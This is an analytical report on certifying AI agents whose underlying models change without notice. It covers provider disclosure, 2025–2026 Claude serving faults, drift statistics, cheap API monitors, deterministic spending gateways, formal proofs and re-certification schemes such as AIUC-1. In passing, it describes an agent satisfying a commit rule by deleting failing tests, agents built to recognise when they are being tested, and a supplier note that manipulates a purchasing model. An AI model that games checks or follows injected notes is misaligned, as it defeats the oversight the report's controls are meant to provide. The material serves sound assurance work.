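Abraham and Bucknall examined how much providers disclose about such changes. They scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API (the interface that lets other software send requests to a model) and seven hosts, which run models for other developers. The scorecard had 29 questions, to be answered from public documents or ordinary API access. One person did all the scoring and attached a quoted passage to each score. A co-author audited whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the providers independently, so the study has no measure of how often two raters would agree.

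All nine providers expose versioned identifiers, but only five document identifiers that customers can pin to keep requesting the same snapshot. Two publish a map showing which snapshot each alias currently points to. Seven publish numerical safety results, but none of the nine gives outsiders a way to link an API response to the evaluation of the version that produced it.

OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. The API offers gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report doesn't specify whether that snapshot produced the results. Anthropic comes closest to linking its test results to the model it released. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, though some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions. Customers still have to trust that the company's servers are running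 the version it tested.

It is technically possible to link a certificate more closely to a deployment. Replicate, one of the seven hosts, labels each deployment with a content hash, a code computed from the deployment's contents that changes if they do. A laboratory could print the hash on a certificate, and a customer could request the same hash a year later. The customer would still have to trust Replicate to run what the hash describes. Hosts could also easily disclose numerical precision, but only Together AI does so for each model.

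A certifier might need permission to run its own checks, because six of the nine providers have terms that ban benchmarking or discourage it with broad restrictions on competitive use.

### Serving faults in 2025

The scorecard measures disclosure, not how often systems change or how much those changes matter. Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of changes that made its products worse.

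*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three faults in the systems that serve Claude models. One began on August 5, 2025, when the routing software started sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic then raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

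The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The third sometimes caused the software to drop the most probable token. Engineers had unknowingly hidden that bug with a workaround since December 2024, and it surfaced when they removed the workaround in August.

Anthropic said its own evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, *Anthropic*, 2025). The company's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that it opened an incident in early September, about four weeks after the first fault began.

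A small fault rate is hard to see in an overall score. Suppose the dock agent normally succeeds 95% of the time, and misrouting makes it fail an extra tenth of the affected bookings. Its success rate would have fallen to 94.92% at first and to 93.4% in the worst hour. A laboratory would need about 2,300 trials, all within that hour, to distinguish even 93.4% from 95% with false-positive and false-negative rates of 5%.

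The faults also affected some users more than others. Once a request went to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud service, which also offers Claude, the share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18%. A laboratory that tested Sonnet 4 through Amazon could have found nothing wrong while customers who used Anthropic directly were having trouble.

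### Product changes in 2026

Claude Code got worse again in March and April 2026, this time because of changes to the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking could make the program appear frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort had performed slightly worse but answered much faster. Users preferred the better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

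On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to reduce computation when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it delete reasoning on every later turn as well. The agent kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

The third change, on April 16, was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. The company had tested it internally for weeks and found no loss of quality. Engineers later removed instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The company withdrew the instruction on April 20.

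None of these changes altered the model's weights, and Anthropic reports that its API was unaffected. A laboratory that had certified Claude Opus 4.6 through the API could have repeated its tests in April and found no difference. Only a laboratory that tested Claude Code itself, with its current settings, could have detected the changes.

The deletion bug would have been difficult to find even then. It got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and then took more than a week to track down. A conformance test normally starts from an idle state, but this bug appeared only when someone resumed an old session. To catch the bug, the laboratory would have needed a test case that paused for an hour partway through.

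Users noticed problems with Claude Code before Anthropic's evaluations detected them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes symptoms that varied with when people used the product and which features they used. Fortune (2026) quotes a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic at first found users' reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, but it credits users who sent specific, reproducible examples with making the fixes possible.

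Anthropic did explain the lower reasoning effort in a message inside the product when it made the change. That message would have helped a certifier decide what to retest, but the old test results would still not have applied to the new default.

### The same name on two dates

Researchers can look for changes without a provider's help by running the same test on different dates. The best-known early comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve, but it got better at questions that required combining several facts. GPT-3.5 improved a lot at the prime number task.

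Chen and colleagues compared versions that OpenAI had labelled as different. Their results show how much could change within three months for a customer whose software always used the latest version, but they don't show that a frozen snapshot had changed.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot model's behaviour changed sharply while its name stayed the same. The study tested how chatbots respond to a user who seems to be losing touch with reality. Another language model played the user in 20-turn conversations, and graders counted bad behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and good ones, such as suggesting outside help. In August 2025, the model called gpt-5-chat-latest showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good. In October, the model under that name showed about ten times as much good behaviour as bad.

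The comparison covered only 14 opening prompts, and the August data came from an earlier run of the benchmark. But GPT-4o got similar scores on both dates, so a change in the test probably doesn't explain the difference. The name of the model whose results changed is an alias for the version used in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had not promised to keep it fixed. A certificate that gave only that name would have covered two models with opposite results.

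Kirgis and colleagues also compared models on the API with what OpenAI presented as the same models on the ChatGPT website. Through the API, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour as on the website and suggested outside help about one-fortieth as often. A laboratory therefore has to request the same model that customers will use and test the agent through the same interface.

### Drift and its baseline

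A model's test results may differ between two dates because its output varies from run to run, even if the model has not changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day, and the next day's version failed a test for safe encoding. The paper suggests that a silent change in the provider's infrastructure was the cause. However, the results come from only three to five runs of each prompt, and the paper acknowledges that some responses passed in one run and failed in another under otherwise identical conditions.

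Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends starting with a null test, which compares a model with itself. Any difference it finds is noise, and a difference must exceed that noise to count as drift. Kaplan notes that Chen and colleagues measured something similar in 2023 and found that the same version gave different results 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another.

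For the dock agent, a laboratory could keep 500 fixed booking requests and record whether the agent accepts, declines or proposes another slot. It should compare these outcomes and ignore the exact text, because two differently worded acceptances have the same effect. Before issuing the certificate, it runs the whole set ten times and finds that two runs differ on 3% of requests on average. The amount of drift at a later date is then

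$$\text{drift} = d_{\text{between dates}} - d_{\text{within one version}}$$

If nothing has changed after three months, a new run should differ from an original one on about 15 of the 500 requests, or 3%. Twenty differences would be weak evidence of drift, since an unchanged agent would produce at least that many about 12% of the time. Forty differences, or 8%, would be very strong evidence, because an unchanged agent would produce that many less than once in a million runs. The estimated drift would then be 5%, the observed 8% minus the expected 3%.

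The laboratory also has to allow for repeated checks. If it raised an alarm at 23 differences, an unchanged agent would set it off in about 3% of runs, or about 11 times a year with daily checks. Raising the threshold to 30 would cut this to about one false alarm every eight years. But at that threshold, if a real change increased the disagreement rate from 3% to 5%, the alarm would sound on fewer than one day in five.

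An agent can drift without getting worse overall. If 20 of the 40 changed outcomes went from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong, the pass rate would stay the same, but some suppliers would notice that their requests now failed.

This method is poor at detecting a rise in rare failures. Suppose the agent double-books with probability $p$ on every request, and the laboratory records only whether it does. Two runs of the same version then differ on about $2p(1-p)$ of requests, or 2% if $p$ is 1%. If an update doubles the failure rate to 2%, the old and new versions differ on about 3% of requests. Over 500 requests, that is about 15 differences instead of 10, a gap too small to distinguish from chance without a much larger sample.

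A model's settings can also hide drift. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, varying how much of it was harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on good advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. If the retailer's provider cut the default reasoning effort, as Anthropic did in Claude Code, a change the original tests had missed might start to affect bookings.

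### Watching a model continuously

Running 500 bookings a day would cost about $5,500 a year, even at three cents each. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a monitor that costs 14 cents a year. Every hour it sends the model a single letter, "x", and asks for one token in reply. It ignores which token comes back and reads the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the likeliest tokens. It then averages these values for each token $i$ over two periods and computes

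$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the two averages and $n$ is the number of tokens. To find out how large $S$ can get by chance, the tester shuffles the measurements between the two periods many times and recalculates it. In laboratory tests on small models, the method could detect a single step of additional training.

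Chauvin and colleagues used it to monitor 189 endpoints (models available from particular providers) for more than four months. Using a strict threshold, they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two said they could not share details and two did not reply.

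The monitor works only if the API returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, 23% of the reachable endpoints did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) introduces a method that needs only the output text. It searches for border inputs, which are prompts where tiny changes to the model greatly alter the outputs, and sends them repeatedly. The sensitivity that makes an agent's behaviour erratic on these prompts also helps reveal changes to the model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a public service that compares each endpoint with its own baseline every few hours and logs stable periods and changes.

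These monitors cannot show whether the dock agent has become worse at booking. For example, one change that Chauvin and colleagues detected was probably only a superficial difference in how the software turned tokens into text. The monitors also cannot detect changes to the retailer's instructions or the calendar, because they send requests straight to the model. They are best used as a cheap alarm that prompts a laboratory to run its own tests.

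### Pinning a snapshot

A customer worried about drift can pin a snapshot instead of using an alias. This would have prevented the reversal that Kirgis and colleagues found. A company that ran its own control software on a pinned model would also have avoided the Claude Code problems, which did not affect the API. Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of observation. If changes to different endpoints are independent, that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.43 changes a year per endpoint.

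The serving faults of 2025 affected requests regardless of which model identifier the customer used, so pinning an identifier is not enough to keep an agent's behavior the same. Three later studies also report changes in models whose identifiers had not changed.

In *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), models acted as investors and read pitches from startup founders who differed only in name and university. Only one of the four models from September 2025 was still available under the same identifier a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size, and the overall pattern of bias was significantly different. A certificate that stated the size of the bias in 2025 would therefore no longer have been correct.

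*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) concludes that fixing a model's weights does not fix its behavior. It reports drift in a Claude model whose weights and configuration Anthropic promises not to change. The model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June and in all runs in a later configuration. It also began refusing two veterinary questions that it had previously answered. One measure of bias halved while a related one stayed exactly the same, so an average over several measures could have concealed the change.

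The third case is less certain. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a dated GPT-4o snapshot as the evaluator in an experiment on agents that adapt to feedback. All eight runs in May 2026 showed a strong effect, and all eight in June showed an effect of exactly zero. The paper attributes the difference to a silent update to the model. A fault in the experiment's software could also produce eight exact zeros, although the researchers checked that the procedure and model identifier were the same in both months. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in the same snapshot from June to December 2025.

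Snapshots also expire. Of the other three models in Facchini's first audit, providers had retired two within a year, and the third was no longer available through the route the audit used. Providers promise between zero and six months' notice, and in both cases Facchini could check, the provider had given less than it promised. A one-year certificate for the dock agent might therefore outlast the agent's model. Moving to another host can keep a model available for longer. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon planned to keep Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic withdrew it. But a new host may use different filters or numerical precision, so the old test results might not apply.

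Providers sometimes change models to block newly discovered attacks, and a customer who has pinned a version may get that protection late or not at all.

A retailer could avoid the provider's timetable by downloading a model with public weights and running it on its own computers. It would control the precision, the serving software and the date of every update, and it could also freeze the calendar software and clear the agent's memory. But it couldn't freeze the suppliers' agents. If an update makes one of them require two acceptances, the unchanged dock agent may start failing with a partner it worked with the day before.

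## Certifying the software around the agent

A provider can replace the retailer's language model overnight without changing the program that checks the retailer's payments. Conventional software like this can also parse messages, check identities, enforce permissions and spending limits, and undo failed transactions. The best argument for fixed test suites is that they still work if certifiers test only this software, not the model. The software has a version number and responds to the same request in the same way each time, and its requirements are usually precise.

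### Passing the MCP and A2A suites

Two agent protocols already have suites of this kind: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which carries messages between agents.

The MCP suite tests the libraries that developers use to build the protocol into their products. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* requires a library to pass 100% of the applicable tests for Tier 1 and 80% for Tier 2. These rates exclude disputed tests, so an error in the suite need not count against a correct library. Model Context Protocol's *Conformance tests required for final SEPs* links the suite to the standard by matching each "must" and "should" in a new feature to a check or a documented exclusion.

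Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* reports an August 2026 audit of the official PHP library, in which the server side passed all 67 tests and the client side passed 10 out of 50. Of the 40 failures, 38 involved OAuth, a standard way for one program to get permission to use another on someone's behalf. Results this specific show developers what to fix and buyers which half of the library to avoid.

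The A2A Project's *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)* tests a running agent. In the edition for protocol version 0.3.0, passing the mandatory tests is meant to show that the agent formats messages correctly, publishes the required description of itself, and lets other agents send messages and retrieve or cancel tasks. If the agent advertises an optional capability, such as streaming, the tests for it become mandatory too. Version 1.0 has equally checkable rules. For example, the Agentic AI Foundation notes that a client must state the version in every request, and that a request without one counts as version 0.3.

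None of these tests checks whether the agent makes good decisions. To reach the A2A kit's "Recommended" level, which the kit describes as "Production-ready with confidence", an agent must pass every mandatory test, 85% of the capability tests and 75% of the quality tests, which cover things like simultaneous requests and unusual characters. The dock agent could reach that level even if it double-booked every afternoon.

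The kit also requires an agent to keep tasks running for a minimum time if their message IDs start with a set test phrase. A compliant product therefore has to recognise when it is being tested. This is harmless in a test of the connection but would invalidate a test of conduct.

### A purchasing agent with a spending limit

Suppose the retailer has a second agent that buys supplies. It can pay only by sending a supplier number, an amount and a currency to a payment gateway, an ordinary program that refuses any payment above $1,000.

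*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) sets out the general design. The model proposes an action from a fixed list, and a checker with no language model in it allows or denies it. If the checker is correct and every action must go through it, nothing the model writes can make a denied action happen. A supplier's note might lead the model to act as if a manager had approved $5,000, but the checker never reads the note.

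The suite for this rule can be short. It should check that the gateway allows $1,000.00 and refuses $1,000.01, and include a few awkward cases such as a negative amount, a missing amount and a foreign currency. If the program only compares the amount with the limit, which the tester can confirm by reading the code, refusing $1,000.01 is good evidence that it will also refuse $5,000. A laboratory that only sampled the agent's behaviour would need about 3 million trials without a failure to show that fewer than one payment in a million exceeds the limit, and it would have to start again with each new model.

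The rule still allows an agent to spend $2,400 with one supplier by making three payments of $800. The gateway could also limit total spending to $3,000 a day, but keeping a total introduces a new kind of fault. Suppose the agent has spent $2,500 and two requests for $500 arrive at the same moment. If the gateway checks both before recording either, it allows both, and the total reaches $3,500. The programmer has to make checking and recording a single step, and the test suite needs a case in which two requests overlap.

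The agent might also be able to pay without going through the gateway, for example by logging in to a supplier's website that has the company's card details. The certificate therefore has to cover the agent's permissions as well as the gateway.

A fixed suite can test rollback too. Suppose the software reserves the money for each purchase, places the order and then pays. The tester makes each step fail in turn and checks that the software has cancelled the order and released the money. Rollback can restore the retailer's own records, but it can't undo a supplier's work once the fabric has been cut. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on runtime checks, lists irreversible effects among the ways agents strain the usual assumptions behind such checks.

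If the gateway is the only way to pay, the retailer can sort its claims by what happens when the provider changes the model:

| Claim | After a change of model |
|---|---|
| No single payment exceeds $1,000 | Still holds |
| Payments total at most $3,000 a day | Still holds |
| Every payment goes to an approved supplier | Still holds |
| At least 95% of purchases are sensible | Needs new tests |
| The agent and the supplier agree on the terms of each order | Needs new tests, and also when the supplier's agent changes |

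The first three claims hold even if the provider never announces the change. They limit the damage but do not make it unlikely, and a bad model could still waste $90,000 in a 30-day month.

### Proofs about the surrounding software

Even a simple gateway relies on libraries to read incoming messages, and a malicious message can crash a faulty library or corrupt its memory. Engineers usually look for such faults by fuzzing, which means running the library on huge numbers of random or altered inputs.

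Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that for any input under 64 MB, the test programs finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

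Tests run from outside a program could easily miss a fault that only one input triggers. A proof covers every input because it works from the program itself. Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Anthropic notes that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

The proofs for the 123 libraries concern crashes, not correct answers. A library that misread $100,000 as $1,000 could satisfy them, and the gateway would then approve the payment. The proofs also assume a model of Linux running on a RISC-V chip, while most servers use x86 chips. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) narrows that gap with a machine-checked proof that covers a complete Linux program on a 64-bit x86 chip. The proof is about the compiled program, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

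Researchers have also started to prove that permission checks work. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey from July, found eleven proposed systems with a formal basis for their rules, but none had a proof that it enforced them correctly. *LEANGUARD* (2026), from November, includes such a proof. It checks actions such as refunds, where the right decision may depend on earlier actions, what the customer has seen, or whether someone has already tried the same refund. It takes these facts from trusted records and allows the action only if the policy permits it. After a refusal, the model can use the feedback to correct its request.

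In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) caution that a proof covers only its own model of the software and its own statement of what the software should do. They work for a company that sells verification, but the misread payment supports their warning. They also recount how the head of Claude Code had a model write a formal version of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. This led to 16 sets of fixes, some of them for race conditions, the kind of fault that let two $500 payments through. Formal methods can therefore improve an agent's control software even when nobody proves all of it correct.

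### Layers with probabilities

A certificate for the gateway does not cover any of the model's decisions. In the May 2026 position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues propose using probabilities to cover some of them.

Their example is a care-home robot that has to visit three rooms. The first layer checks the robot's plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules. The second checks current conditions and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls the robot's movements and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor. They argue that no single check could do all three jobs, because the necessary information arrives at different times.

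Each layer has a contract, which states that if some assumption holds, the layer will meet its guarantee with a given probability. The first layer's guarantee supplies the second layer's assumption, and so on. For illustration, Bensalem and colleagues give the layers success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%. The failure rates add up to 23%, so the robot is safe at least 77% of the time, however the failures are related:

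$$P(\text{safe}) \ge 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 - 2 = 0.77$$

A certifier can get a better figure by measuring each layer only on the cases that earlier layers handled correctly. If the second and third layers then succeed 94% and 96% of the time, the result is $0.95 \times 0.94 \times 0.96$, or about 86%. The certificate is useful only if the layers are very reliable. To guarantee 99% overall with the simple sum, each of three equally reliable layers needs a success rate of about 99.7%.

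If several layers use the same language model, a single misleading prompt can make them all fail together. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge this but say the bounds remain valid, though too cautious. That is true of the simple sum of the failure rates when each layer guards against a different danger. Suppose three layers each fail in 5% of runs, always the same runs. The sum guarantees safety in only 85% of runs, while the robot is actually safe in 95%.

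Shared failures are more dangerous when one layer is a backup for another, because two checks that use the same model may miss the same bad payments.

One of the paper's formulas also goes wrong when layers fail together. It takes the simple sum and adds, for each pair of layers, the chance that both fail in the same run. The paper presents the result as a lower bound on safety, but it is an upper bound. If all three layers fail in the same 5% of runs, the formula subtracts those runs three times and adds them back three times, giving 100% safety when the true figure is 95%. In the paper's example, it gives 83.0%, slightly above the exact 82.6%. A certifier should use the simple sum instead.

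Using different models in different layers helps less than it might seem, because leading models are trained on much of the same data. Bensalem and colleagues suggest basing the layer that controls movement on a separate model of the robot's physics. They also say that a certifier must measure the probabilities again whenever the language model changes. The payment gateway's guarantee does not need to be rechecked when the language model changes.

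### Writing the rules in advance

The gateway works because somebody could write its rule down, but a rule against buying more than the retailer needs is much harder to write. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes that conventional security software applies formal rules to structured data, while agents' guardrails often have to judge ordinary language. No formal rule language exists for that yet, so many guardrails use a language model as the judge, which brings back the variation the fixed software was supposed to avoid.

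Even a precise rule may not capture what its author intended. *ActPlane* (2026), a system that enforces rules through the operating system, gives the example of a rule that prevents an agent from committing code until a test command succeeds. An agent could comply by deleting the failing tests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) accepts that enforcement guarantees depend on the policy being correct, and treats reliably translating ordinary language into formal rules as an open problem.

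Language models can help translate written policies into formal rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system in which a model drafts and criticises these rules. On a benchmark of medical tasks, they covered much more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded rules. The survey of permission systems doesn't count enforcement as deterministic if a language model writes the code for it. That is reasonable if the model writes new code for every task. But a certifier could have people check the rules once and then freeze them. The same request would then always get the same decision, including any wrong decision caused by a mistake in the translation.

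Strict rules also make an agent less useful. Suppose the purchasing agent places 500 orders a month and a person must approve any order above $1,000. If 5% of orders exceed that limit, the person has 25 to approve. If the retailer lowers the limit to $200 and 40% exceed it, the person has 200 to approve and may stop reading them carefully. The suite should include payments that the gateway must allow, so that a gateway that refuses everything fails the test. But how often the agent completes a worthwhile purchase still depends on the model, so the laboratory has to measure that by sampling.

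### When both agents follow the rules

Rules that are sensible on their own can conflict. Suppose the retailer's gateway never pays before the supplier sends a shipping notice, and the supplier's software never ships before it receives payment. Each product enforces its rule perfectly and earns a certificate, but the two can never complete a sale together.

Conventional methods can find this fault. If both firms publish their rules as finite-state machines, a program can search the combinations of states for one in which neither side can proceed, without running either language model. For ten developers with one set of rules each, it would check 45 pairs, which takes far less computation than running millions of trial conversations.

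The search covers only what the firms have written as formal rules. It wouldn't have found the dispute over a second acceptance, which came from the instructions to one agent and the other's reading of a message. It would also miss a misunderstanding about quantity. A supplier's agent might offer "40 chairs, packs of four" for $800. The purchasing agent expects 40 packs, but the supplier sends ten. The retailer is 120 chairs short, even though the payment is below the limit, the supplier is on the approved list and every message is valid.

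## Re-certification in practice

When the purchasing agent gets a new language model, its spending limit stays intact, but a laboratory has to test its conduct again. Protocol certifiers already require some re-certification. The IPv6 programme, for example, made vendors with older logos reapply. Agents need re-certification far more often, and several certifiers and regulators have worked out rules for it.

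### Triggers, scope and status

A re-certification scheme has to settle what starts a re-test, how much the laboratory repeats, and whether the certificate stays valid in the meantime.

The simplest approach is to re-certify on a fixed schedule. This needs no information from the developer, but it can miss problems that start and end between tests. The three changes that made Claude Code worse in 2026 all began and ended between March 4 and April 20. A quarterly test on a random day would have had about a one-in-six chance of taking place while the software was deleting the agent's reasoning, and a 4% chance of taking place while the limit on answer length was in force.

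A change to the agent is a better trigger for re-certification if somebody declares it, because the laboratory can then test the new version before customers use it. In July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures agents, proposed a list of such triggers to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Its *Response to Consultation* lists changes to the model, instructions, tools, permissions, memory and hosting, as well as new kinds of customers and serious incidents.

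If every item on that list led to a full re-test, the dock agent would almost always be under test. AIUC therefore prefers a targeted reassessment wherever the developer can show which parts the change didn't affect. This is easy to show for a payment gateway that never reads the model's text, but much harder within the agent, where instructions, tool results and memory all feed into the same model. Anthropic's limit on answer length, for example, lowered the quality of Claude Code's work even though it looked like a change of style.

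The third trigger is drift. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) describe a register of a bank's agents that automatically changes an agent's status when its reasoning drifts from an approved baseline, when an agent it depends on fails validation, or when the provider's API shows a new model version. They tested the drift monitor in a simulation with 17 agents. When they set the alarm threshold by comparing two halves of the baseline, a common method, the monitor flagged about 90% of the unchanged agents in the highest risk tier. Small samples differ more by chance than large ones, so the threshold has to be set using samples of the same size as those the monitor will compare in use. With that correction, the false alarms disappeared and the monitor still caught every agent that had drifted.

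False alarms matter more if they stop the agent from working. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's scheme, an agent without a valid status cannot run, and neither can any agent that depends on it. In their simulation, one agent's failure blocked six other agents. AIUC's proposal has milder options, such as conditional approval and restriction. A restricted dock agent could keep proposing slots while a person approved each acceptance.

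The drift monitor also relies on the agent's written reasoning. AIUC advises against treating such text as authoritative because it may not match the steps the model took. It recommends records of tool calls, permissions and results instead.

### One model update, step by step

Suppose the dock agent's provider announces that it will retire the agent's model snapshot in 60 days and offers a successor. The current certificate lists the old snapshot and the versions of the instructions and the calendar software.

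Chishti and colleagues propose a way for customers to control such updates. The customer writes down the behaviour it needs, groups its tests by type of risk, and blocks the update if any group misses its threshold. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, format every structured output correctly and commit no security violations. Separate thresholds prevent a gain in one group from hiding a loss in another.

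They admit that they chose their thresholds by intuition. How strict a limit of zero violations is depends on the number of tests. An agent that commits a violation in 2% of tests has a 67% chance of completing 20 tests without one.

For the dock agent, the update could go like this:

1. **Scope.** The software that builds the messages hasn't changed, so the laboratory runs its short fixed suite once as a check. It plans to sample all of the agent's conduct again, because a new model could alter any of it.
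2. **Shadow running.** The new version receives copies of real proposals, but only the old version's replies go out. The retailer can compare their decisions without risking a double-booking. This cannot show how suppliers would have answered the new version, so the laboratory also pairs it with a small pool of reference partners.
3. **First attempt.** The laboratory allows two attempts per update. It runs 380 new cases and accepts up to 26 failures, which gives an agent with 90% success at most a 2.5% chance of passing on each attempt. The new version fails 31 cases, many of them involving notes with conditions.
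4. **Repair and second attempt.** The retailer instructs the agent to refer conditional notes to staff. This is another change to the agent, so the laboratory repeats the whole conduct test with 380 fresh cases. The agent fails 17 and passes.
5. **Limited release.** The new version handles a tenth of bookings for two weeks under a conditional certificate, then takes over. The laboratory adds the new snapshot and instructions to the certificate.

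The old version remained certified and in service throughout. If the new version had failed twice, the retailer could have kept the old one until day 60. After that, the retailer would have had no certified agent, and staff would have had to take the bookings.

A silent update removes most of these protections. By the time anyone detects it, the new model is already answering suppliers and the old one may no longer exist. The retailer can then only restrict the agent or switch it off until the laboratory has tested it.

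### AIUC-1

The closest existing scheme for agents is AIUC-1, a private standard that AIUC launched in 2025. Outside auditors check the vendor's controls, and AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, a certificate lasts twelve months, and the vendor needs technical testing at least every three months to keep it valid.

The July 2026 edition has 51 requirements. Six involve regular outside testing of the agent for harmful outputs, answers outside its scope, risks specific to the customer, invented facts, unsafe tool calls and resistance to attacks. The rest cover safeguards, policies, plans and records. The text of the testing requirements sets no pass rate or minimum number of trials.

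Between the quarterly tests, the vendor decides what counts as a significant change. AIUC-1 calls for approval of a new model, a material change to the main instructions or a change to the safeguards, and gives a 10% shift in evaluation results as an example of another change that should qualify. A named person at the vendor gives the approval after internal testing. A 10% threshold is loose for a reliable agent. If the dock agent's success rate fell from 95% to 86%, its failure rate would almost triple, but the change would still be below the threshold.

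ElevenLabs, a voice AI company with an AIUC-1 certificate, reports that its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, an average of 417 per category. If the tests were independent draws from a stated population and the agents had passed them all, 417 tests would rule out a failure rate above about 0.7% in a category, at 95% confidence. Without the number of failures and the population, the count shows how much testing was done but not how reliable the agents are.

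Zeltser objects to the scheme's incentives in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The vendor chooses the auditor and decides which agent and tools to submit. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The Cloud Security Alliance adds that AIUC's team helps applicants fix their gaps before testing them. Zeltser compares the arrangement to that of credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that losses on a badly certified agent would fall on their own insurance business. That gives AIUC a reason to be strict about failures that lead to claims, but less reason to worry about failures the policy doesn't cover.

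Zeltser also advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate itself reflects only the annual audit.

The scheme is gaining established partners. AIUC has joined with the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, October 19, 2026). Their new offering combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a report in which accountants assess an organisation's controls over its information systems (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The SOC 2 criteria may soon change, since the AICPA is consulting on new ones (Umesh, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, 2026). Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, lists BDO and Grant Thornton among the other auditors. BlackLine, which makes financial software, has gained AIUC-1 certification (Bramwell,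 *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, November 18, 2026).

### Changes approved in advance

Medical device regulators faced the same problem earlier, because makers of AI devices wanted to retrain them after approval. Since December 2022, US law has let a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its application. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

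The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing each one, and the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release any change that fits it and passes the planned tests, without a new application. If a change fails the tests, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. A significant change outside the plan still needs a new application.

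The plan for a program that flags suspected strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the program still finds at least 95% of strokes in a separate set of scans. The manufacturer can't lower that figure after seeing a disappointing result. But the FDA has judged only the test, not the new version, so it relies on the manufacturer to run the test honestly.

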